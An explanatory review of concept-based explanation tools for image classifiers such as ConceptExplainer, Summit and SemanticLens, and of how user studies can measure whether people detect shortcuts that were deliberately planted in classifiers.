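An outline shows that the picture contains a patch belonging to the concept, while the influence value is the picture's sensitivity to the concept. That value can be positive for "stripes" even if the picture has no stripes. This may be why a participant in the system's user study could not understand how concepts could have a strong positive influence on pictures that the network still got wrong.

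### The zebra scenario

Huang and colleagues illustrate the system with imagined sessions by Michael, a user with no expertise in AI. The scenarios show what the designers hope a user will notice and are not observations of real users.

In the first session, Michael looks at the map of all concepts and picks out the darker clusters, which contain more influential concepts. He clicks on cluster 13. Its two most influential concepts, one from "zebra" and one from "lionfish", both look like stripes. He loads the two categories into the middle panel and sees several lines between their cards, mostly joining stripe patterns. He concludes that the network recognises both animals by their stripes.

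He then opens the list for "zebra". The top three concepts are all stripe patterns, while noise and backgrounds such as desert and grassland rank lower. Michael takes this to mean that the background has little effect on the network's classification, which matches his own view that it is largely irrelevant.

Finally, he looks through the matrix and clicks on a picture of zebras that the network classified as "llama". The zebras are very small, and the main concepts in the picture are grass and sky. He concludes that the network did not detect stripes and relied instead on less influential concepts. He sees the same kind of error in several other pictures.

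The conclusion about stripes is reasonable, since stripe concepts have high TCAV scores for both animals. The lines between the two cards are weaker evidence because they depend on how many clusters the software makes.

The display does not justify the conclusion about the background. The list ranks concepts by TCAV score, which does not measure the size of an effect. Grassland could therefore rank well below stripes and still have the larger effect in the pictures where it raises the classifier's score for the class.

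The llama picture is also evidence against Michael's view of the background. If the network chose "llama" because of the grass and sky, the background decided the answer. He could open the list for "llama" to see whether grassland ranks high there. To test his explanation, he would need to change the picture, for example by cropping it so that the zebras fill the frame, and run the network again, which none of ConceptExplainer's panels does.

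### The tiger cat scenario

The second session starts from the map of categories. Michael hovers over the circle that contains "zebra" and finds "tiger" there too. A neighbouring circle, coloured red to indicate below-average accuracy, contains "tabby" and "tiger cat", a domestic cat with a striped coat. He selects "tiger", "tiger cat" and "tabby".

The confusion matrix shows that the network classified 11 pictures labelled "tiger cat" as "tiger". Michael clicks on the number, and all 11 pictures look like tigers to him. He concludes that the labels in ImageNet are wrong.

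Next he looks at the card for "tiger cat", where most of the concepts have negative influence. He opens the list and finds that many are random or incomprehensible patches, so he concludes that the network has not learned a sensible representation of a tiger cat. The concept in the bottom row, which has the most negative influence, is a tiger's stripes. He thinks this helps explain why the network classifies so many tiger cats as tigers.

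Michael then uses the matrix to find individual pictures that contain the stripes. Several of the misclassified ones again show tigers, and the tigers tend to be small. He concludes that the stripes had no positive influence because they were too small for the network to detect.

These conclusions have very different support:

| What Michael concludes | Does the display justify it? |
|---|---|
| Some pictures of tigers have the label "tiger cat". | Yes. He can see the animal and the label, and does not need the concept scores. |
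| The network has no sensible idea of a tiger cat. | No. The incoherent patches may be due to how ACE grouped them, or to the tigers among the pictures it used. |
| The stripes concept helps to explain the confusion with tigers. | Partly. A step towards tiger stripes lowers the "tiger cat" score, but this does not show what decided any particular prediction. |
| The stripes had no positive influence because they were too small. | No. The score measures the response to a step towards stripes, whether or not the picture contains any. |

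A simpler explanation for the negative score is that the patches came from real tigers. Their stripes would then be good evidence for "tiger" and against "tiger cat", and the network would be using them correctly.

The mislabelled tigers are the most reliable discovery in either session. Michael set out to check the network's reasons and instead found 11 pictures that the network had classified correctly but that had the wrong label. He needed the confusion matrix to know where to look and the individual pictures to see what had happened. The list of concepts alone would have suggested that the network was at fault.

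### Why a user needs both views

Huang and colleagues argue that class-level explanations are easier to understand but can mislead because they summarise many individual predictions. Users who have both views can notice contradictions between them and use one to check a hypothesis formed from the other.

The llama picture illustrates how a concept can rank first for a category and be missing from a picture in that category. The scores in this table are invented:

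| | TCAV score for "zebra" | Close-up of one zebra | Distant herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.96 (ranked first) | Visible | Too small to form a patch |
| Grassland | 0.60 (ranked sixth) | Not visible | Fills most of the picture |
| Prediction | | Zebra | Llama |

The class-level column is accurate, but a user who applied it to the distant herd would give the wrong reason for the prediction. A score of 0.96 on 50 pictures means that a step towards stripes does not raise the zebra score for two of them. If both were pictures of distant herds, the network might have a regular problem with distant animals that hardly affected the summary.

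A class summary can also hide a concept altogether. Suppose snow raises a category's score in 25 of 50 pictures and lowers it in the other 25, by a large amount each time. Snow's TCAV score is 0.5, so ConceptExplainer's significance test is likely to remove it. Snow then appears in neither the list nor the matrix, because the two share their rows, so looking at individual pictures will not reveal its influence.

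Explanations of single pictures have the opposite weakness. If one highlights grass in a picture of a cow, the user can't tell whether the network usually relies on grass or only did so this time. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) point out that checking explanations one by one soon becomes tiresome, and that a user has to compare many of them to find what is typical of a category.

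In another of Michael's sessions, the two views work well together. He selects seven categories of vehicle in the class-level view and finds that many of them share concepts such as car windows, car sides, wheels and urban backgrounds, but that the urban background is not influential for "jeep". He then looks through the jeep pictures and finds desert and woodland but no cities, which suggests a reason for the exception.

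The same session also shows how easily a user can accept a shortcut. Michael thinks the urban background makes sense because people usually photograph cars in cities, yet he had considered grassland irrelevant to zebras, even though they usually appear in front of it. A network that relied on city streets might fail to recognise an ambulance in a field. Neither view prompts the user to apply the same standard to both backgrounds.

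### Other ways to divide the work

ConceptExplainer finds and ranks the concepts, and the user decides what each one represents and whether it makes sense. Other tools divide these jobs differently, and many are for experts.

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) left the grouping and naming to people. They started with a bird classifier that had 4,096 features in one of its last layers, too many for anyone to inspect. For each of 12 species, they trained a small additional network to reproduce the classifier's score from only five features. Using these networks left accuracy unchanged for 11 species and raised it slightly for the twelfth.

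For each picture, the software kept the smallest set of features that made up at least 90% of the positive part of the score, and highlighted the region behind each one. This produced 1,502 regions for 691 pictures, about two per picture. Five annotators sorted the regions into groups and named them, without trying to identify the species. Each explanation then listed the names given to the picture's regions, with "other" for any region an annotator left unnamed. The annotators found recognisable concepts in a large share of the regions and agreed to a significant extent but not completely, so the explanation of a prediction could depend on who named the regions.

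With ConceptExtract, the user does even more of the work. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe this tool for model developers in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*. They built it because automatic grouping may produce concepts that people don't recognise. The user looks through image patches, chooses a concept such as "shadow", and marks some patches as examples and others as counterexamples. A small network learns from these labels and estimates how likely every other patch is to contain the concept. The user then corrects its mistakes, especially the confident ones, and the cycle repeats. The tool can then show how the concept affects the model being checked, for example whether shadows make it miss objects on a road.

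This approach produces concepts that mean something to the user, but the user has to think of them first. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by marking the patches where the model made errors, so developers can start with those.

Summit shows how a network combines features from layer to layer. It uses InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the same network as in ConceptExplainer. Hohman and colleagues treat each channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern across the picture, as one feature. Summit counts how often each channel is among the most active for a category's pictures, and draws the important channels as a graph. Lines show which channels in one layer contribute most to those in the next. For each channel, the user sees a computer-generated image that activates it strongly, and can also view ten patches from real pictures that do the same.

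Hohman and colleagues used Summit to examine "tench", a yellow-brown fish that the network classifies accurately. The early layers had many channels for fingers, hands and people, but channels for fish bodies and scales appeared only in a middle layer, and there were none for a fish's eyes, face or fins. Most of the training pictures showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, the researchers examined "lionfish", which people avoid holding because of its venomous spines, and found no channels for people.

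They concluded that the network uses people to recognise a tench. This is plausible, but the graph is based on how active the channels are. Channels for hands would be active in pictures of hands whether or not they raised the score for "tench".

Summit was also for experts. Its creators wrote about the needs of model developers and presented it to machine-learning researchers. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) also maps a network's internal parts, but first groups the units, or neurons, that detect the same concept. Huang and colleagues classify both NeuroCartography and ConceptExtract as tools for experts, and describe their own as the first interactive concept-based system of this kind for non-experts.

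Two tools from 2025 automate more of the judgement. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use a sparse autoencoder to describe a collection of pictures rather than a classifier. The autoencoder reads the activations of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and a language model writes a short description of each concept. ConceptScope then sorts the concepts for each category into three types:

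- Target concepts are needed to recognise the category, such as a sea turtle's shell.
- Context concepts occur with the category but are not needed, such as the sea behind the turtle.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually common in the category, such as a beach.

The software decides whether a concept is a target, a judgement the user would make in ConceptExplainer. It covers the concept's region in each picture, then covers everything else instead, and each time measures how well CLIP can still match the picture to the category's name. CLIP may have shortcuts of its own. If it had learned to associate turtles with beaches, the software might treat the beach as a target concept.

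About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. A network trained on them could learn to use the beach as a shortcut, but ConceptScope's description of the data cannot show that it did. Choi and Lim therefore divided test pictures into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual, and measured the accuracy of 34 image classifiers. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, followed by only the target, only the bias, and neither. This grouping is a useful compromise between the two views because it lets people find exceptions without looking at every picture. It doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the groups may differ in other ways.

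*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents software that examines the classifier itself. For each neuron, the software collects the pictures that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers, then averages the lists. The same model can turn words into a list of the same kind, so a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons that match it best.

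For an audit, the user writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For "ox", valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones included palm trees and an Indian person. A chart shows how well each neuron matches each list, with larger dots for neurons that matter more to the prediction. In the network that Dreyer and colleagues tested, neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the "ox" prediction. In all 26 other categories they checked, the network also used spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

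They then tested the ox result on computer-generated pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox. When a picture had only one of the three features, its ox score was nearly always lower than that of a real ox picture. When all three appeared, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time. A user could not have learned this from the chart, which shows the importance of each neuron separately.

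The method describes neurons automatically, but in an audit a person still writes the two lists and inspects any neurons that match neither. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the team's institute, says that the method functions without human intervention, which is true only of the descriptions.

| Tool | What the software does | What the person does | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptExplainer | Finds, ranks and links concepts | Interprets the patches and judges the reasons | Non-experts |
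| Interactive Naming | Reduces the features and highlights regions | Groups and names the regions | Annotators |
| Summit | Draws a graph of active channels | Interprets the channels and their connections | Model developers |
| ConceptExtract | Learns a concept from labelled patches | Chooses the concept and labels examples | Model developers |
| NeuroCartography | Groups neurons that detect the same concept | Explores the groups | Experts |
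| ConceptScope | Finds, describes and sorts concepts in a dataset | Reviews the biases | People who audit datasets |
| SemanticLens | Matches neurons to written concepts | Writes the lists and inspects what is left over | People who debug or audit models |

### How many concepts to show

All of these tools have to leave something out. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied how many concepts people can handle and how many they want. Their 125 crowd workers rated their experience of machine learning, on average, between "have heard about" and "know the basics". Most saw photographs of places with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the concepts they could see.

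Longer lists took more time and led to more mistakes. With 8 concepts, participants took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture and recognised 71.7% of the concepts that were present. With 32 concepts, they took 46.2 seconds and recognised 56.8%. The extra work did not help them identify the network's prediction from four options. The concepts they marked pointed to the right one 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32.

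The researchers also asked participants which length they would choose, showing them how often explanations of each length matched the network's predictions. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32.

This limit is approximate, because there was no option between 32 and 64, and the most popular choice was 16. The participants also had no personal stake in the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list in exchange for a more accurate explanation. The same could be true of a doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic model.

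One of their own examples, which explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, gives an idea of what a short list leaves out. The list starts with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table, and ends with −0.1 for a flower. The absolute values of the weights add up to 23.2. The eight largest account for 11.9, or about half. The other 29 are all small, but together they add up to 11.3, more than twice the weight of the bed. How much this matters for a given picture depends on which objects are in it. A new explanation fitted with only eight concepts may also do better than the first eight rows of a long one.

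ConceptExplainer is well within the limit, with an average of about 8.5 concepts per category after filtering. But the user doesn't see what the filters removed, and can't tell how much of the network's behaviour the remaining concepts explain. TCAV scores don't show this either, because each is a separate share of pictures and they don't add up to a total. Interactive Naming can do better because its features add up to the category's score. The software can guarantee that the explanation covers 90% of the positive part of that score, and the user can see from the label "other" that something in the explanation has no name.

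What a tool hides matters as much as how much it hides. Interactive Naming leaves out all the evidence against a category. In the tiger cat scenario, the tiger stripes were in the bottom row because they had the most negative influence, so a list of the top five concepts would have omitted them. Summit has a slider that hides less important channels, but it measures importance by how often a channel is among the most active. A copyright tag that appeared in 2% of a category's pictures would therefore be among the first things hidden, even if it determined the prediction whenever it appeared.

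Hiding neurons that have no recognisable name is also risky. When Dreyer and colleagues first labelled the neurons behind "ox", some matched none of the concepts they had prepared. They inspected these neurons by hand and found palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. A display that showed only labelled neurons would have left out all three.

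## How to judge whether a user's check succeeded

Huang and colleagues tested ConceptExplainer on ten people. Nine were graduate students in computer science at Arizona State University, and the tenth was an analyst with two years' experience at a data company. None had expertise in deep learning, had heard of concept-based explanations, or had used ImageNet or GoogLeNet. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average.

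After a short introduction to TCAV and ACE and some practice, the participants did three tasks while thinking aloud:

- They judged the concepts of two categories, one that the network classified with over 90% accuracy, such as "tench", and one where accuracy was roughly 10% to 30%, such as "seashore". They said which concepts they could understand and which influence scores made sense.
- They compared two categories that the network confuses, such as "police van" and "ambulance", and said what the concepts had in common and what set them apart.
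- They looked at seven kinds of vehicle and said what the network had and had not learned about vehicles.

They then explored freely for at least ten minutes. Anyone without ideas could ask the researchers for a suggestion, which was to check whether the network worked sensibly on categories it classified well. Only one participant asked. At the end, all ten rated the interface on seven-point scales. Nine gave one of the two highest ratings for ease of understanding, nine for ease of learning and six for ease of use.

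### What the participants found and where they got stuck

One participant objected that background patches topped a category's list and that concepts in the middle should have ranked higher. A couple of participants noticed, without prompting, that some pictures labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. One of them had wondered why tiger stripes were among the concepts listed for a domestic cat, then found the answer in the pictures. Several participants looked through a category's pictures to see what they had in common before interpreting its concepts. The designers had not planned for this, but it is a sensible habit because it shows which backgrounds are common in the data.

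Some concepts had no visible pattern, and participants lost time trying to make sense of them. Four people struggled to match concepts with regions of a picture. Three were puzzled by the influence values for single pictures. One asked why some tiger cat pictures were misclassified although the concepts had a strong positive influence on them. Another asked why the network classified cabs correctly when all the influences were negative, and a third why the letters "police" counted against "police van". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot answer such questions with the interface.

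### Why positive influence can go with a wrong prediction

The influence value is the sensitivity of one category's score to a concept. As a rate of change, it does not show how high the score already is or how high the other categories' scores are, and the network's prediction depends on both. These invented numbers reproduce two of the puzzles:

| | Picture of a tiger cat | Picture of a cab |
|---|---|---|
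| Score for the correct category | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Highest other score | 13.0 ("tiger") | 9.0 ("jeep") |
| Sensitivity of the correct category's score to a concept | +2 | −2 |
| Correct category's score after a step of 0.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Prediction before and after the step | Tiger (wrong) | Cab (right) |

The step also changes the other scores. If the concept is stripes, the "tiger" score might have a sensitivity of +3 and rise to 13.3. The gap between "tiger" and "tiger cat" would then grow from 2.0 to 2.1, so stripes would push the network towards the wrong answer even though they raise the "tiger cat" score. To tell which way a concept pushes the decision, a user needs the sensitivity of the "tiger cat" score minus the "tiger" score, here 2 − 3 = −1.

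Sensitivity also differs from contribution. Suppose a category's score is 2 × (amount of stripes) + 3 × (amount of whiskers). Its sensitivity to stripes is 2 in every picture, but stripes contribute nothing to the score of a picture that has none. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of text classifiers, therefore multiplies the sensitivity by the amount of the concept present. For a weighted sum like this one, the result is exactly the concept's contribution.

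The "police" letters are harder to explain. The score may peak at a certain amount of lettering, so that either adding more or removing the letters would lower it. Or the concept vector may partly represent something else in the patches, such as the door of a police car. Someone would have to blank out the letters and run the network again to see whether they helped.

ConceptExplainer includes a competing category in one place. When the user hovers over a police van that the network took for an ambulance, the interface shows the influence of both categories' concepts. The values for "ambulance" are slightly higher, which Huang and colleagues think explains the error. But these values are still rates of change, and those for "ambulance" could also be higher for a police van that the network classified correctly.

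### What the study could not establish

Nobody knows whether the participant who objected to the background patches was right, because the researchers had not established beforehand what GoogLeNet used. The network may have relied on the background for that category, in which case the participant had found a real flaw. Or the background may have had a tiny but consistent effect, which is enough for a high TCAV score, and the objection was a false alarm. The researchers could not check the reasons behind any other verdict either.

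The ConceptExplainer study also had no comparison group that worked with only the pictures and accuracy figures. The tool displays each category's accuracy, so participants who found the concepts for "tiger cat" senseless may have been influenced by knowing that the network did badly on it. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the interface was usable and supported their design goals. The study is reasonable evidence for both, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people can use the interface to verify a classifier.

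### Who counts as a non-expert

The participants were non-experts in that they had no expertise in deep learning, though a couple had a casual familiarity with AI. But computer science students are used to histograms and matrices, which fill much of ConceptExplainer's screen. A nurse might find the same interface much harder. Huang and colleagues refer to "model users" in the conference abstract but "non-expert users" in the full paper. These are different groups, since someone who uses models every day can know a lot about them.

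Other researchers would classify the participants differently. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts anyone with a background in programming, IT, machine learning or computer science as a technical expert, which covers at least nine of the ten. It notes that studies have repeatedly found that such people respond differently to explanations. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study with users of a bird identification app, graded participants' knowledge of AI as low, medium or high and recorded their knowledge of birds separately. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for inspecting language models with 13 philosophy graduate students before designing their tool.

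Many studies do not adequately describe their participants. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heat maps that highlight parts of a picture, found that at least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, but 16.2% gave no information about their participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies in healthcare do not assess what participants know about AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that most studies rely on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and recommends reporting expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately.

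### What different outcomes prove

Studies of explanations measure several outcomes, and most of them do not show whether a person can verify a model:

| Outcome | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | They like it or find it clear. |
| Trust | Rate their trust in the model | They are willing to rely on the model, which may be flawed. |
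| Simulatability | Predict the model's output | They can anticipate the model on cases like those tested. |
| Flaw detection | Accept or reject models that the researchers know to be flawed or sound | They can tell flawed models from sound ones. |
| Joint accuracy | Make decisions with the model's help | The person and the model do well together, for whatever reason. |

Satisfaction and trust are the easiest outcomes to measure, and researchers still use them. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which presents a tool that explains image classifiers to end users through concepts, asked people whether they agreed that an explanation was useful. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether an explanation was sufficient and whether it made them trust the classification. Someone who gave the snow detector the highest trust rating would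 raise the average even though they had failed the check.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested empty explanations, which mostly restated facts from the instructions, and concluded that researchers should not rely on subjective ratings without objective measures. Still, in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people's ratings of how predictable a system was helped forecast whether they would predict its output correctly. But people can have a better experience without measurably learning more. In a study with 61 non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues found that their tool was less mentally demanding than an existing one, but the comparison of what people had learned was inconclusive.

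An older experiment shows that the choice of outcome can reverse a conclusion about which explanation is better. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given share. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When 183 people predicted the AI's decision, they preferred and trusted the similar meals. In a more realistic task, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals.

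### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests whether people can predict a model's output. It is more demanding than a rating because a prediction can be wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model will do if the input changes.

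A person who had never noticed the snow could still predict the husky classifier's answers for eight of the students' ten pictures by naming the animal. Their misunderstanding would show only on the two misclassified pictures. A counterfactual question such as "What will it answer if we remove the snow?" tests directly whether the person knows the classifier's reason.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed the help that people get from recognising the picture. They showed 200 people, about a third with a technical background, wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The correct class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A highlight marked this stretch, but in some groups the researchers moved it so that it covered the stretch only partly. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants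 predicted the AI's answer for 20 more lines:

| Overlap of the highlight with the correct stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Named the correct rule | Said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

With the least accurate highlights, people did hardly better than guessing, yet more than a third said they understood the AI. Even with perfect highlights, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly named the correct rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern, though some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

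The AI in the study by Baer and colleagues was always right and had a good reason, which matters for verification. They point out that they did not test an explanation that accurately reveals a bad reason, which a user must recognise to reject a model that relies on a shortcut.

### Language models in place of people

Because user studies are expensive, *ConSim* by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues uses language models instead of people to predict a classifier's answers. The language model receives a description of the task, usually with the most important concepts for each class, and sometimes example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation and other settings for about $7. Two of the methods for finding concepts ranked below giving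 no explanation.

The explanations made no detectable difference when the language model had the real class names. The researchers suspected that the model was doing the task itself without using the concepts, for instance by inferring from a biography that the person was a surgeon. When they replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer language models and found problems with both versions. With real class names, the language model often scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the language model had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled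 both.

When the class names were anonymized, an explanation could score well just by revealing what each name stood for. The researchers built one that did only this, linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing on more of the classifier's errors. Testing on more errors makes sense in studies with people too, because they can also predict a classifier's output by doing the task themselves. *ConSim* acknowledges that it is unknown whether people would rank the methods as language models do.

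### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher specifies the possible facts, how likely each is, the available actions and the payoff for each combination. In a check for shortcuts, the fact is whether the model is flawed, and the actions are to accept or reject it. Guo and colleagues then define three values:

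- Theoretic value = *R*(case) − *R*(prior). An ideal decision-maker who sees all the details of a case earns *R*(case) on average, and one who knows only how common each fact is earns *R*(prior). If the difference is small, no explanation can help much.
- Human-complementary value = *R*(case) − *R*(human). Here *R*(human) is what the ideal decision-maker could earn from people's unaided decisions alone. The difference is what people have not already worked out.
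- Behavioural value = *B*(with) − *B*(without), the difference that the explanation makes to real people's average payoff.

One proof shows that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's prediction, because the software computed the explanation from these. It can help only people who don't make full use of that information. But the proof takes the model as given. If two classifiers both label the same picture "wolf", one because of the face and the other because of the snow, a faithful explanation could help even an ideal decision-maker identify which classifier it was.

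Guo and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words still raised it by 7. Better accuracy with an AI's help therefore does not show that people learned anything true about the model. In another experiment, where people judged the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

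One of the paper's own tests comes closer to verification. The task was to decide whether a text classifier had been trained on toxic comments, given the classifier's most important sparse autoencoder features. Showing five features raised accuracy by 4 points, a much smaller gain than an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with three. But a language model stood in for the human, so the result is weak evidence of how people would perform.

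### Why hits need false alarms beside them

Suppose a user inspects ten classifiers, five with a shortcut and five without, and accepts or rejects each one. Rejecting a flawed model is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Here are four possible users:

| User | Hits (of 5) | False alarms (of 5) | Correct verdicts (of 10) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
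| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Balanced | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1.35 |

The user who rejects everything catches every flaw without looking at any explanations. In a study that included only the five flawed models, this user would score higher than the balanced one. The husky experiment also tested only a flawed model, so an explanation that simply made people more suspicious could have produced the same fall in trust.

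*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. The usual measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Because *z* is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, the table uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A *d*′ of zero means that the user rejects sound models as often as flawed ones.

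A high hit rate can also reflect both real ability and too much suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models to oversee an AI's recommendations, reports a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. By the formula, *d*′ is about 2.1, so these overseers could tell good recommendations from bad ones quite well, but they rejected more than half of the good ones.

Which user is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both kinds have a weight of 1, the balanced user's errors total 2 and the suspicious user's total 3. If accepting a flawed model has a weight of 4, the balanced user's errors total 5, the same as rejecting everything, while the suspicious user's still total 3. It also depends on how common flaws are. If only 5 of 100 models were flawed, a user with the balanced user's error rates would reject 4 of them along with 19 sound ones.

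Ten verdicts are too few to judge one person, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. A user can also reject a flawed model for the wrong reason, such as a few incoherent patches unrelated to the shortcut, so researchers should ask users what they think is wrong as well as whether they accept the model. To score either answer, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, which they can get by planting a shortcut in the training data.

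## Experiments with models that have a known flaw

The 2016 husky study suggested that explanations are good at exposing shortcuts, but in several later studies people struggled to find faults using explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) noticed that explanations had mostly succeeded when someone already knew about or suspected the shortcut. They therefore planted shortcuts in training data and measured whether explanations revealed them. They also asked 200 people to judge the resulting classifiers, and warned only some of these people that a shortcut might be present.

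### Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

The researchers worked with three tasks: estimating a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they altered the training pictures of a single category, for instance all the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They used three alterations:

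- a tag with the letters "MGH", like the hospital markings on real X-rays
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which they class as "non-visible" because people hardly notice it.

A tag in the training data gives a network the opportunity to use a shortcut, but the network may not take it. To check, Adebayo and colleagues defined a spurious score. For a shortcut *c* and the category *j* that it accompanied in training,

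spurious score = P(the model assigns *x* + *c* to *j*, given that it does not assign *x* to *j*)

where *x* is a picture without the shortcut and *x* + *c* is the same picture with the shortcut added. Suppose a model places 200 untagged X-rays in other age groups, and 180 of them switch to "before puberty" when someone pastes in the tag. The score is then 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every category.

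Models between 0.1 and 0.85 fell into neither group. The experiments therefore compare almost complete reliance on a shortcut with almost none, which should be the easiest contrast for an explanation to reveal. Researchers still use this design, sometimes with finer steps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), pictures of clothes have a coloured patch, a particular background or a colour tint as the shortcut, which matches the category in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures, compared with 10% by chance for ten categories.

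### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

Before involving people, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations. Four of the methods they used produce heat maps, which colour each pixel by its importance for a category's score. One of these, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to 50 copies of the picture, calculates how fast the score changes with each pixel in each copy, and averages the results.

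The researchers measured how alike two heat maps look on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used this scale for three measures. The results here are for SmoothGrad on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
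| Known shortcut | The flawed model's map of a picture with the shortcut, and an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut | High | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Unknown shortcut | The flawed and the sound model's maps of a picture without the shortcut | Low | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| False alarm | The flawed and the sound model's maps of a picture with the shortcut | Low | 0.55 | 0.49 |

When the model used the tag and the tag was in the picture, the heat map largely highlighted it, but it hardly ever highlighted the blur. The false-alarm result for the tag is worrying, because the sound model's map looked moderately like the flawed model's. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the sound model's map with the ideal map of the shortcut. The similarity was above 0.4 for every heat-map method in every task, although the sound models ignored the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted might therefore reject a model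 for something it doesn't do. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back from the score to the pixels, highlighted the tag best on hand X-rays (0.81) but also had the worst false-alarm result (0.68).

The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heat maps would not alert a user, but a similarity of 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps differed quite a lot. That difference would not necessarily alert a user, however, because two sound models trained from different starting weights may also produce different maps, and a user with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

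This measure also applies only when the user does not know about the tag and none of the pictures on the screen has one. An unknown shortcut is much harder to find when it is also missing from the pictures the user inspects. In practice, somebody who has never thought about hospital tags may still open an X-ray that has one and notice it, as the students in the husky study noticed the snow without being told about it.

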